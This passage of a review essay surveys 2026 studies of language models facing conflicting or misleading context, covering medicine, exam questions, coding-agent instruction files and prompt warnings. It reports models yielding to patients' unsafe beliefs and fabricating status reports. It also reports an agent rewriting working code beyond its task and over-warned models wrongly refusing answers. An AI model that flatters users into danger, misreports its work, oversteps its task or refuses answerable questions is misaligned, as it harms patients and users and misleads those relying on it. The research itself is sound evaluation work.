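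Each question in these datasets has at least two acceptable answers, and the plausible passages supported a different one from GPT-5.2's original answer. The drop to 33.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model answered two-thirds of the questions falsely. It failed to report its original answer, but the passages may have justified the change.

Sun and colleagues also added explanations of why the passage disagreed with what the model had learned. These improved answers when the task was to follow the passage but worsened them when it was to ignore the passage. Repeating the passage to match the added length helped the model follow it at least as much, and worsened answers less when the model had to ignore it. So an explanation can make a model rely more on a document without making it better at judging whether it should.

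These conflicts can also distort results when a language model grades the answers. When GPT-4o graded 50 answers, it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case it marked an answer wrong for repeating a passage's dangerous advice about toothache, although the task was to check the answer against that passage.

### False medical claims and their sources

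A contradicting statement can be a single sentence with an authoritative source attached. In *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), the added sentence was a false medical claim supporting one wrong option, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. The researchers tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 questions. Adding the false claim lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% and made 51.5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

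The effect of a false claim depended heavily on its apparent source. Claims attributed to a guideline or hospital document turned 69.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 65.2% for claims with no source and 18.5% for claims attributed to the patient. Discounting patients' claims helped here because every claim was false, but a model that generally did so would also discount a patient's report of an unrecorded allergy.

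When the prompt contained a true sentence for the right option and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. But 18.7% of the originally correct answers became wrong, so the added sentences must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

A panel of clinicians, students and researchers judged 34 of 89 sampled responses both wrong and potentially seriously harmful. The sample had a higher share of wrong answers than the full test, so this fraction doesn't show how often models give harmful advice. The panel also found that the official answer was still clearly correct after the false claim was added in only 84.3% of the questions it checked, so some of the changed answers may have been defensible.

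More reasoning lowered the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 abandoned from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised it for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

A false claim can persuade a model without supporting evidence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* used most of the same questions to compare invented evidence with a bare statement that a wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time with the evidence and 49% of the time with the bare statement. It didn't mention the bare statement in 87% of the responses the researchers checked, so a doctor reading the answer would often not know what had influenced it.

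### Experts, majorities and stated reliability

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested bare claims on 1,000 general exam questions in each of five languages, taken from MMLU-Pro (English) and IndicMMLU-Pro (Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu). Four models answered with reasoning off, first without a claim and then after a sentence naming a wrong option.

When the sentence attributed the choice to a subject expert, the models switched to it in 41.1% of the cases they had first answered correctly, compared with 12.5% when it attributed the choice to most people who had seen the question. The switch rate with the expert attribution ranged from 17.0% for GPT-5.4 to 66.0% for Gemma 4 31B.

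Following an expert can make a model more accurate. Accuracy was 49.9% with an irrelevant sentence in place of the expert's claim, 84.9% when the expert named the right option, and 30.0% when the expert named the wrong one. At these rates, adding the expert's choice would raise accuracy as long as experts were wrong less than about 64% of the time. The limit may be lower in practice, because real experts' errors would probably mislead the model more often than wrong options picked at random.

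The researchers also described the source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, each model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

GPT-5.4 looks best in the last column, but Gemma's behavior may be more reasonable. Gemma answered about 60% of the questions correctly without a claim. Suppose its errors are unrelated to those of a source that is right 90% of the time. If the two disagree and one of them is right, the odds in favor of the source are

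$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.1} = 6$$

For a source that is right 20% of the time, the same calculation gives odds of 6 to 1 in favor of Gemma. A model that used the stated figures well would usually follow the better source and ignore the worse one, as Gemma roughly did. Qwen3-32B treated the two sources alike. These odds are averages, and a model that is very sure of a particular answer should be harder to persuade.

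Models switched more often on harder questions. In English, across the four kinds of source without a stated reliability, they switched 6.6% of the time on easy questions and 27.8% on hard ones. Claude switched more often in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu (20% to 24%) than in English (3.8%), which may be partly because the questions in the Indian languages were different and harder.

### Correct and mistaken clinicians

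A fair test of deference needs sources that are sometimes right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, and again after reading a clinician's list. That list came either from an expert, and included the correct diagnosis, or from a mistaken clinician, and omitted it.

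On average, the expert's list raised the share of responses that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points, and the mistaken list lowered it by 5.4 points. Some of the gain may come from models copying the expert's list, so it isn't clear that their reasoning improved. The mistaken list lowered GPT-4o's share by 29.8 points but hardly changed Gemini 3 Pro's.

The researchers then had the models choose one diagnosis and presented an argument for another. These are some of the results, in percent:

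| Model | Accepted a correct argument when wrong | Accepted a mistaken argument when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4 | 45.7 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5 | 5.6–7.3 |
| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 11.9 | 6.6 |

Reasoning made GPT-5 much better at resisting mistaken clinicians and much worse at accepting correction. The cases a reasoning model still gets wrong may be harder to argue about, which could explain part of the drop in accepting correction.

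Giving reasons for a mistaken diagnosis had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5, run without reasoning, gave up the correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician explained the mistaken one and 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time with the explanation and 73.9% without it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an explicit argument more critically and treat a bare assertion as a clinician's judgment, but they did not test this.

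### Why instructions exchange one error for another

Telling a model to trust the document makes it more willing to follow documents in general, and telling it to distrust the document makes it less willing. Neither instruction indicates which document is wrong. A warning that stops the model from accepting the leaflet's 8 g may also stop it from accepting the 2 g in the liver patient's record.

Telling a model which source to use can have a very large effect. In Jeripity Venkata's test, models followed the false sentence almost every time when told to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Telling models to use their own knowledge would therefore prevent many errors if the document were wrong, but cause many if it were a correct update.

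Milder instructions can also lower accuracy. When Ming and colleagues added their instruction about conflicting answers to prompts whose passages contained no conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 10 to 14 points when the models were warned about false medical context. But that test contained only false claims, so it could not measure how many true claims the warning would make models reject.

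Whether an exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual level, and kept the answer with the higher relative confidence. This correction raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a test where half the documents were wrong. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 conflicts in which either the model or the document is right, leaving out answers that matched neither.

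| Wrong documents | Method | Adopted the document's error | Kept its own error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No correction | 304 | 21 | 325 |
| 500 | Correction | 107 | 85 | 192 |
| 100 | No correction | 61 | 37 | 98 |
| 100 | Correction | 21 | 153 | 174 |

The correction prevents many errors when half the documents are wrong, but it causes more errors than it prevents when only a tenth are wrong. The two methods break even when about a quarter are wrong. The break-even point will be different if one kind of error is much more harmful, as with a fatal dose.

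Changing the prompt can sometimes reduce the harm from mistaken context without losing the benefit of correct context. Lopez and colleagues had the clinician add that they were not confident in their reasoning. With this statement, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost when given mistaken lists, and they kept the benefit of expert lists. The format probably helped, since a model can list its own diagnosis alongside the clinician's without choosing between them. When only the top diagnosis counted, the statement did little or nothing to protect GPT-5 and Gemini from mistaken lists.

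The statement also did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous advice. Without any safeguard, GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the mistaken clinician's potentially fatal recommendations at least once in 20 runs. With the statement, a system prompt describing the clinician as inexperienced, or both, the rate was between 37.0% and 51.9%. Judging by the percentages, there were apparently only 27 such recommendations, so the differences are uncertain, but the results give no reason to rely on these prompts.

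Evidence about the particular fact can reduce both errors by helping the model tell a correct document from a mistaken one. When Zhou and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources on difficult questions, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7% with the same tools. A search could expose the leaflet's printing error, but only the liver patient's records or doctor could confirm that patient's limit.

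## Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on software by itself. The model can search a project's files, edit them and run commands, and the program adds the result of each action to the prompt until the model stops. To fix an invoice total that is one cent too low, an agent might search for "total", open the file it finds, change the rounding and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error and tries again.

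Most agents also read a context file when they start work. OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The same text enters the prompt for every task in the project, so any benefit or harm recurs.

### What context files contain

A context file usually combines background with instructions. These lines are invented, apart from the warning, which paraphrases a real file:

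| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Overview | "The code that reads invoices is in src/parse." |
| Command | "Run the tests with pytest tests/." |
| Convention | "Store amounts of money as whole cents." |
| Warning | "The full test suite takes more than 20 minutes." |

The companies that make agents encourage developers to write these files because an agent otherwise has to work out a project's structure and conventions again in every session. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* that more than 60,000 repositories (project folders with their history of changes) use the AGENTS.md format. An agent can also write the file.

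The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes the format, advises developers to write exact instructions. "Run the tests before submitting" leaves the agent to decide which tests to run and from which folder, whereas a full command specifies both. The foundation considers a copied list of directories much less useful.

### Success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether context files help agents complete real tasks. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which collects problem reports from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories. In both sets, the agent changes the code and hidden tests determine whether the change works.

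The SWE-bench projects have no context files, so the researchers had agents generate them. The developers of the 12 other repositories had written their own, so the researchers could compare agents' results with no file, a generated file and the developers' file. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Agent and model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, generated | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated | New tasks, developers' |
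|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 48.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Generated files lowered average success by 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench and by about 2 on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these differences is statistically significant. The largest changes for single agents were with Qwen, which gained 7.9 points with the developers' files, and Sonnet, which lost 8.0 with generated ones. Each change amounts to 11 tasks out of 138, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so these results don't justify concluding that files help weak models and hurt strong ones.

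The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* has stated its results more mildly over time. Its first abstract said that context files "tend to reduce task success rates," a workshop version reported "no improvement," and the latest version says that the files do not generally improve success. When InfoQ (2026) covered the paper in March, the figures were a 3% loss with generated files and a 4% gain with the developers' own. Neither set of figures supports the original claim for context files in general, because the developers' files showed a slight gain in both.

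### What the agents did differently

The agents acted on the files. They ran more tests, read and searched more of the project, and used the tools that the files named. For example, they ran uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Part of that difference may come from the projects, since those whose files mention uv probably depend on it. But the agents also used such tools more with a file than without one on the same tasks.

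GPT-5.2 produced 20% more reasoning tokens when it had the developers' instruction files to follow. When the researchers removed the sections on testing from GPT-5.2's generated files, the cost per task fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench, but success rates did not change significantly. The extra testing therefore accounts for a good part of the expense.

Repository overviews did not help agents find the relevant files sooner. The researchers counted the steps an agent took before it first opened or edited a file changed by the real fix, and context files did not meaningfully lower that number. GPT-5.1 mini took considerably more steps when there was a context file, because it searched for the file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the text was already in its prompt.

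Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that generated files mostly repeat information in the project's other documentation. To test this, they deleted that documentation and reran three of the four agents. Generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The gain is small, but it suggests that a context file helps more when the agent can't find the same information elsewhere.

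Rewriting the task descriptions had a much larger effect than adding any context file. A language model had written the descriptions for the new tasks, so the researchers had it rewrite the SWE-bench descriptions in the same way. Without a context file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the real fix and was told not to reveal it, but some of the solution may have leaked anyway. The gain therefore probably overstates what a developer could achieve by describing a problem more clearly before solving it.

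All of these tasks are in Python, which models know well from training. Context files might help more with an obscure language or an unusual set of tools.

### Missing information or missing skill

Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (July 2026) tested newer models, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. The 17 tasks came from three Python repositories, and Claude attempted 15 of them. The agent worked with no context file, with the whole file in its prompt, or with a project wiki whose pages it could open when it chose to. Three attempts per task and condition gave 288 scored runs.

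| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Neither agent's success rate changed measurably, but the experiment could have missed even a very large effect. In Khatri's own simulations, a design of this size would detect a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. Many of the tasks also gave no information about the effect of context, because an agent either always passed or always failed them. On four tasks that Codex sometimes passed, it succeeded in 7 of 12 runs (58%) with no context and 5 of 12 (42%) with each kind of context, a difference of only two runs.

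Khatri attributes the result to the agents' lack of skill, not a lack of information, after reading attempts that failed only a few of the hidden tests. One task called for code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that waits for a request to fail and then tries again. In another, the agent identified which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly. When Khatri reran these two tasks with both agents, the context file never turned a consistent failure into a success. Claude solved the token task in two of three attempts without the file, one of three with it and none with the wiki.

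The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one researcher's reading of four near misses, and the line between skill and information isn't always clear. A sentence such as "Renew tokens before they expire" would have given the agent the design choice it missed, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it and written it before the task came up.

This also limits the size of the effect any experiment could find. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, and 5 of those failures come from a fact that a context file could have supplied. Even a perfect file could then raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. Its other lines would affect only how the agent goes about the remaining tasks. Khatri's experiment would very probably have missed a gain of that size.

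### Evidence that the files help

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favorable result on success rates, from an April 2026 experiment with Claude Code and Opus 4.6. The experiment compared seven kinds of rule file with no file on 58 SWE-bench tasks, chosen because the agent solved them about half the time. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without a file and between 56.9% and 63.8% with one, depending on the kind of file. Randomly chosen rules did as well as a set curated by experts. The researchers suggest that having rules makes the model more careful, whatever the rules are.

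No single file did significantly better than no file, so the evidence that the files help rests on all seven having scored higher. That would be unlikely by chance if the seven comparisons were independent, but they all share one baseline, measured with a single attempt per task. If that baseline happened to be low, every file would look helpful. In another experiment in the same paper, the agent solved 60.3% of the tasks without rules, averaged over three attempts. Two of the seven files did better than that, one did the same and four did worse.

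The evidence on speed is better. Lulla and colleagues took 124 changes that developers had made to 10 repositories and had Codex recreate them with and without the repository's AGENTS.md file. No change exceeded 100 lines or five files.

| Measure | Without the file | With the file | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median run time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Mean run time | 162.9 seconds | 129.9 seconds | −20.3% |
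| Median output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| Mean output tokens | 5,745 | 4,591 | −20.1% |

The reductions in time and output are statistically significant, but the researchers did not test whether the code worked. They checked a sample of 50 tasks to confirm that the agent had made real, relevant changes. An agent that finished early because it skipped something would still look efficient by these measures.

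These savings are hard to reconcile with the 20% rise in cost that Gloaguen and colleagues measured, especially since both groups ran Codex with a model from the GPT-5.2 family. Task size may be part of the reason, because skipping a brief search saves a larger share of a run that takes only 99 seconds. Khatri found no change for Codex, which averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions. Khatri attributes the savings to the mechanics of putting a longer text into the prompt, but a longer prompt should add work, not shorten the run by a quarter. The effect of context files on speed seems to depend on the project and the task, but nobody has yet established how.

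One case suggests how a context file can save time. Among Khatri's three repositories, only opshin, a compiler for a specialized language, had a context file with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude started the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the file in the prompt, it did so 2.44 times, and average run time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. With the same text available as a wiki page, it started the suite 1.67 times.

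Khatri noticed this only after looking through the data, and the drop isn't statistically significant. It appeared in three of the four tasks with counts, and Codex was no faster on this repository. More than three complete runs of a 20-minute suite would also take over an hour, but Claude spent only 2,689 seconds in total, so many of the runs must have stopped early, or the suite was faster than stated in the file. Even so, the warning is a good example of a useful line, because an agent can't tell how long a test suite takes by reading the code, and knowing this changes what the agent should do next. It doesn't help the agent write a correct change, though, and Claude's success rate stayed about the same.

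### File size, position and contradictions

Advice on context files often concerns their form, such as keeping them under 300 lines. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, May 2026) tested several such features in a factorial study, which varies them separately and in combination. The agent worked on two TypeScript projects across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. One instruction in CLAUDE.md required the comment "// @tracked" on the first line of every function the agent wrote or changed, and a script counted how many functions had it.

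| Feature | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 60.0% at 25 lines, 65.2% at 100, 67.7% at 250, 64.0% at 500 |
| Position of the instruction in a 250-line file | 67.7% at the top, 64.0% in the middle, 61.8% at the bottom |
| Number of context files | 67.7% with one, 68.2% with two, 61.7% with four |
| Second file that contradicts the instruction | 63.7% without it, 64.1% with it |

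None of these features had a statistically detectable effect. A further analysis found positive evidence that length and contradiction had little or no effect. For position and the number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about 6 points. Results might differ for files of several thousand lines, and compliance tends to decline when a prompt contains many separate rules.

The result on contradictions is narrow because the two instructions were not equally firm or specific. The instruction to include a comment used the word "MUST" and cited an internal audit system as the reason. The contradicting file asked more generally for clean function bodies without comments inside them. Two equally firm and specific rules might interfere with each other more.

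The task affected compliance more than the form of the file did. When the agent built a new analytics page, 71.3% of its functions had the comment, compared with 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. The decline was steepest for the analytics page, where compliance in one type of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the late ones. On a task that added a login system, the overall trend was flat. McMillan found the decline after seeing the data and recommends that others confirm it. A developer who needs a rule followed every time could have a script check the finished code.

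Without the instruction, none of the 524 functions in the main baseline had the comment, so a single line in a context file changed the agent's behavior in nearly two-thirds of cases. The instruction had no detectable effect on how many of the project's tests the code passed, once McMillan allowed for differences between tasks. This is expected, since a comment can't make code work or fail. An instruction affects success only if it changes something that success depends on, and a high compliance rate isn't evidence that it does.

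### Following a file that is out of date

Some instructions do affect success, and an agent that follows an outdated one can do damage. A team may change how its code works and forget to update the context file, so the file and the code conflict. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe a case at the software company Supabase, where a file given to agents still listed React 18 for 13 days after the team had moved the project to React 19.

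Xu and Wu tested whether agents follow the instruction file or the existing code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For instance, the file might specify Python's print function for messages where the code used Python's logging system. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. When the agents had no further guidance, 90.1% of their choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code.

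Claude flagged the conflict between the file and the existing code in 79 of its 80 runs, but followed the file anyway. In one reply, it described the existing code as violating CLAUDE.md. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 runs. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two accounts reach the model. The context file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. In Claude Code, the file also follows a notice that such instructions override default behavior. Companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated line in a context file gets the same priority as a current one.

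The researchers then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation contradicts it and to report each contradiction. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting working code, both agents reported conflicts in every run, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. This is the clearest gain in success from an added instruction in any of these experiments, and it came from correcting harm caused by another instruction.

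In this test, the file was always the outdated source, which favors an instruction to trust the code. Suppose a team decides to replace print with logging and adds the rule to its context file before changing the old modules. An agent told to trust the code would probably keep writing print. Asking the agent to report disagreements is safer, because a developer who knows about the plan can then correct it.

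## Warnings, long rule lists and stated reasons

A prompt safeguard is an instruction that a developer adds to prevent a known kind of error. Two examples are the sentence that stopped coding agents from following outdated files and the base-rate prompt that halved the share of diagnoses that followed a misleading cue. In both cases, the researchers knew exactly which error to expect. Most safeguards are more general: a warning against a class of mistakes, a list of rules that grows after each failure, or a rule with a reason attached.

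### Warnings against making things up

In Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's test on Balzac's fiction, both prompts told the model to give the answer the text clearly implied if it didn't state one outright. The prompt with the warning also told the model to respond "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text neither stated nor implied the answer. It prohibited assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up." The other prompt gave the model no standard way to decline, so some of the drop in fabrication may come from the permission to decline rather than the ban on assumptions and invention.

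The researchers call the loss of correct answers a "Safety Tax." Across all text lengths, almost all of the loss occurred in ChatGPT-5-mini. When the text filled that model's context window of 272,000 tokens, the warning lowered its accuracy from 89% to 72% at finding facts and from 88% to 68% on questions that required an inference. The warning changed Claude-4.5-haiku's average scores by less than a point. With the warning, DeepSeek-v3.2-chat avoided fabrication more often (91.2%, up from 86.7%) and lost only 0.7 points at finding facts.

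Those results are for facts planted together in one paragraph. In another test, the researchers scattered ten facts through a full context window in nine patterns, some concentrated in the middle and others near the ends. The table shows the average results across the nine patterns, in percent.

| Model | Facts found, no warning | Facts found, warning | Fabrication avoided, no warning | Fabrication avoided, warning |
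|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 81 | 81 | 94 | 99 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 72 | 49 | 70 | 91 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 34 | 31 | 83 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 98 | 89 | 96 | 99 |

Here the warning lowered DeepSeek's score for finding facts by 9 points and raised its score for avoiding fabrication by 3. ChatGPT-5-mini's score for finding facts fell by 23 points, mostly because in two of the patterns it went from finding six of the ten facts to none. It also scored 100% for avoiding fabrication in both, but a model would get the same score by answering "Not mentioned" to everything.

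Each pattern had only one set of 30 questions per prompt, and a model that starts declining may continue to the end of the set. Ten failures in one set are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent failures. In a third pattern, ChatGPT-5-mini found no facts even without the warning, so the warning didn't cause all of its trouble with scattered evidence.

If a nurse asks whether a long patient record mentions any drug allergies, the warning may stop the model from inventing one. But it may also lead the model to answer "Not mentioned" when the record does list an allergy, which is a dangerous mistake. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that a gentler warning would cause fewer wrongful refusals but allow more fabrication, though they tested only one wording.

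With some long documents, models may already wrongly refuse to answer more often than they make up answers. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models about an invented reference work. The models made up no answers to 5,760 questions about facts that the work didn't contain. But when a question included a false figure for the model to correct, Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of the time with the shortest text and 89.6% of the time with about 128,000 tokens.

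### Warnings about what the model cannot see

Some errors occur because the prompt lacks information the answer depends on. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, recorded the questions skin cancer patients asked while practicing wound care on a mock wound. A researcher answered them through a voice-only assistant. Of the 160 questions that needed a response, 67 depended on something the care instructions couldn't settle, such as which object the patient was holding.

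The researchers then gave the questions to seven language models. With only the conversation to go on, the models made at least one error in 68% of responses on average. Adding the full 14-step procedure lowered this to 63%, and adding a handout on aftercare lowered it to 55%. But adding the procedure also caused 35 responses to start telling the patient about a later step too early, while only 7 stopped doing so.

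Bali and colleagues then added explicit warnings to the prompt, telling the models not to assume anything about the patient's situation that they couldn't observe, to offer a description or ask a question instead, and not to move on before the current step was complete. Six models, three of them newer, still made errors in an average of 47.5% of responses. The best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%. Bali and colleagues report that the warnings helped but give no average for the same six models without them, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

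All five types of error persisted:

| Type of error | What a model did despite the warnings |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Told a patient to remove the adhesive bandage that represented the wound |
| Assuming something unseen | Confirmed that a packet it couldn't see was Vaseline |
| Moving on too early | Told a patient who was still drying their hands to put the supplies on the counter |
| Not answering | Told a patient who was trying to identify the non-stick dressing to take it out of the bag |
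| Ignoring known facts | Responded that it didn't know whether the counter was clean, although the patient had just cleaned it |

Some of these errors are minor, and the exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o did most of the grading. Its judgments of whether a response contained an error matched the human consensus only about 84% of the time. The Vaseline case, however, is easy to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the packet without seeing it, both with and without the warnings. The medical expert answered that the Vaseline is in a labeled packet, which lets the patient check.

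A warning may work better when the model has something to check its answer against. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, telling an agent to compare each claim about its progress with the results of its own actions "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its tests, though Anthropic gives no figures. The agent had those results in its prompt, whereas the wound-care prompts contained nothing that could show what was in the packet.

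### Warnings against giving in to a patient

A model can also abandon correct information under pressure. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe medical belief. The patient first asks about it, then cites personal experience, friends and family, and outside material such as articles or videos. In the fifth message, the patient demands agreement. The researchers tested 20 models, most of them open-weight, with and without an explicit instruction not to give in. They also tried both versions with a persona for the model. The figures are percentages.

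| Prompt | Unsafe agreement | Safe advice | Unclear response | Conversations with any unsafe agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 92.9 |
| Plain, with warning | 43.9 | 34.7 | 21.5 | 77.8 |
| Persona | 57.3 | 23.8 | 18.9 | 94.2 |
| Persona, with warning | 42.8 | 33.1 | 24.1 | 82.5 |

The warning lowered unsafe agreement by about 14 points with either prompt. However, an increase in unclear responses, which neither supported nor rejected the belief, accounted for about a third of that reduction. More than three-quarters of the conversations still contained at least one unsafe response.

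Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Across all four prompts, only 5.9% of the models' first responses were unsafe, but the rate rose to 58.5% as soon as the patient cited personal experience and to 75.7% by the final message. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the patient, even though its prompt contained the warning.

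The choice of model mattered more than the warning. Averaged over the four prompts, GPT-5.4-Mini's rate of unsafe agreement was 21.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 66.1%. Reasoning also made a large difference for some models. In conversations about medication, GPT-OSS-20B gave an average of 1.57 responses before its first unsafe one, where 5 would mean it never gave an unsafe response. The warning raised this average to 2.10, high reasoning effort to 3.55, and the two together to 4.43. But the reasoning version of Phi-4-Mini gave an unsafe response sooner than the ordinary version in all 12 comparisons.

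A language model graded the responses and counted a response as unsafe if it mixed a caution with practical support for the belief. Two people who checked 500 of its judgments mostly agreed with it. A more serious limitation is that every patient in the test was wrong, so the results can't show whether the warning would also make models dismiss patients who are right.

### Following many rules at once

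After each failure, a developer can add another rule. Eliav tested the effect of adding rules by having five models write short essays while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Every prompt included five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word. The table shows the percentage of essays that satisfied every rule. Each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules.

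| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

With 80 rules, three of Gemini Flash's essays and one of Qwen 27B's satisfied every rule, so the claim in Eliav's abstract that no model's essays did so by that point is slightly too strong. With 120 or more rules, no essay from any model satisfied them all.

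Some decline is unavoidable. If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, and success on one rule doesn't affect the others, the probability that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{all}) = p^n$$

A model that follows each rule 97% of the time would follow all of 10 rules about 74% of the time, but all of 80 rules only about 9% of the time ($0.97^{80} \approx 0.087$). To follow all 80 in nine essays out of ten, it would have to follow each rule about 99.87% of the time.

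The real decline was much steeper than this. Sonnet's 93.8% with 10 rules corresponds to following each rule about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 60% of its essays should have satisfied 80 rules, but none did. Eliav found a similar collapse when counting only the five rules that were in every prompt. Adding rules therefore created more chances to fail and also made the models break rules they had followed when the list was short.

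The rules may have interfered with each other, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay makes its length harder to control. Unrelated rules might interfere less. In McMillan's test of context files, compliance with a single rule didn't measurably depend on whether the file had 25 lines or 500.

No format for the list was consistently best. When 160 rules were moved from the system prompt to the user's message, the share of rules followed rose 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell 8.7 for Gemini Flash. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it has around 40 rules, for example by splitting the rules across several steps or adding a separate check, but didn't test whether this helps.

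### Emphasis and conflicting rules

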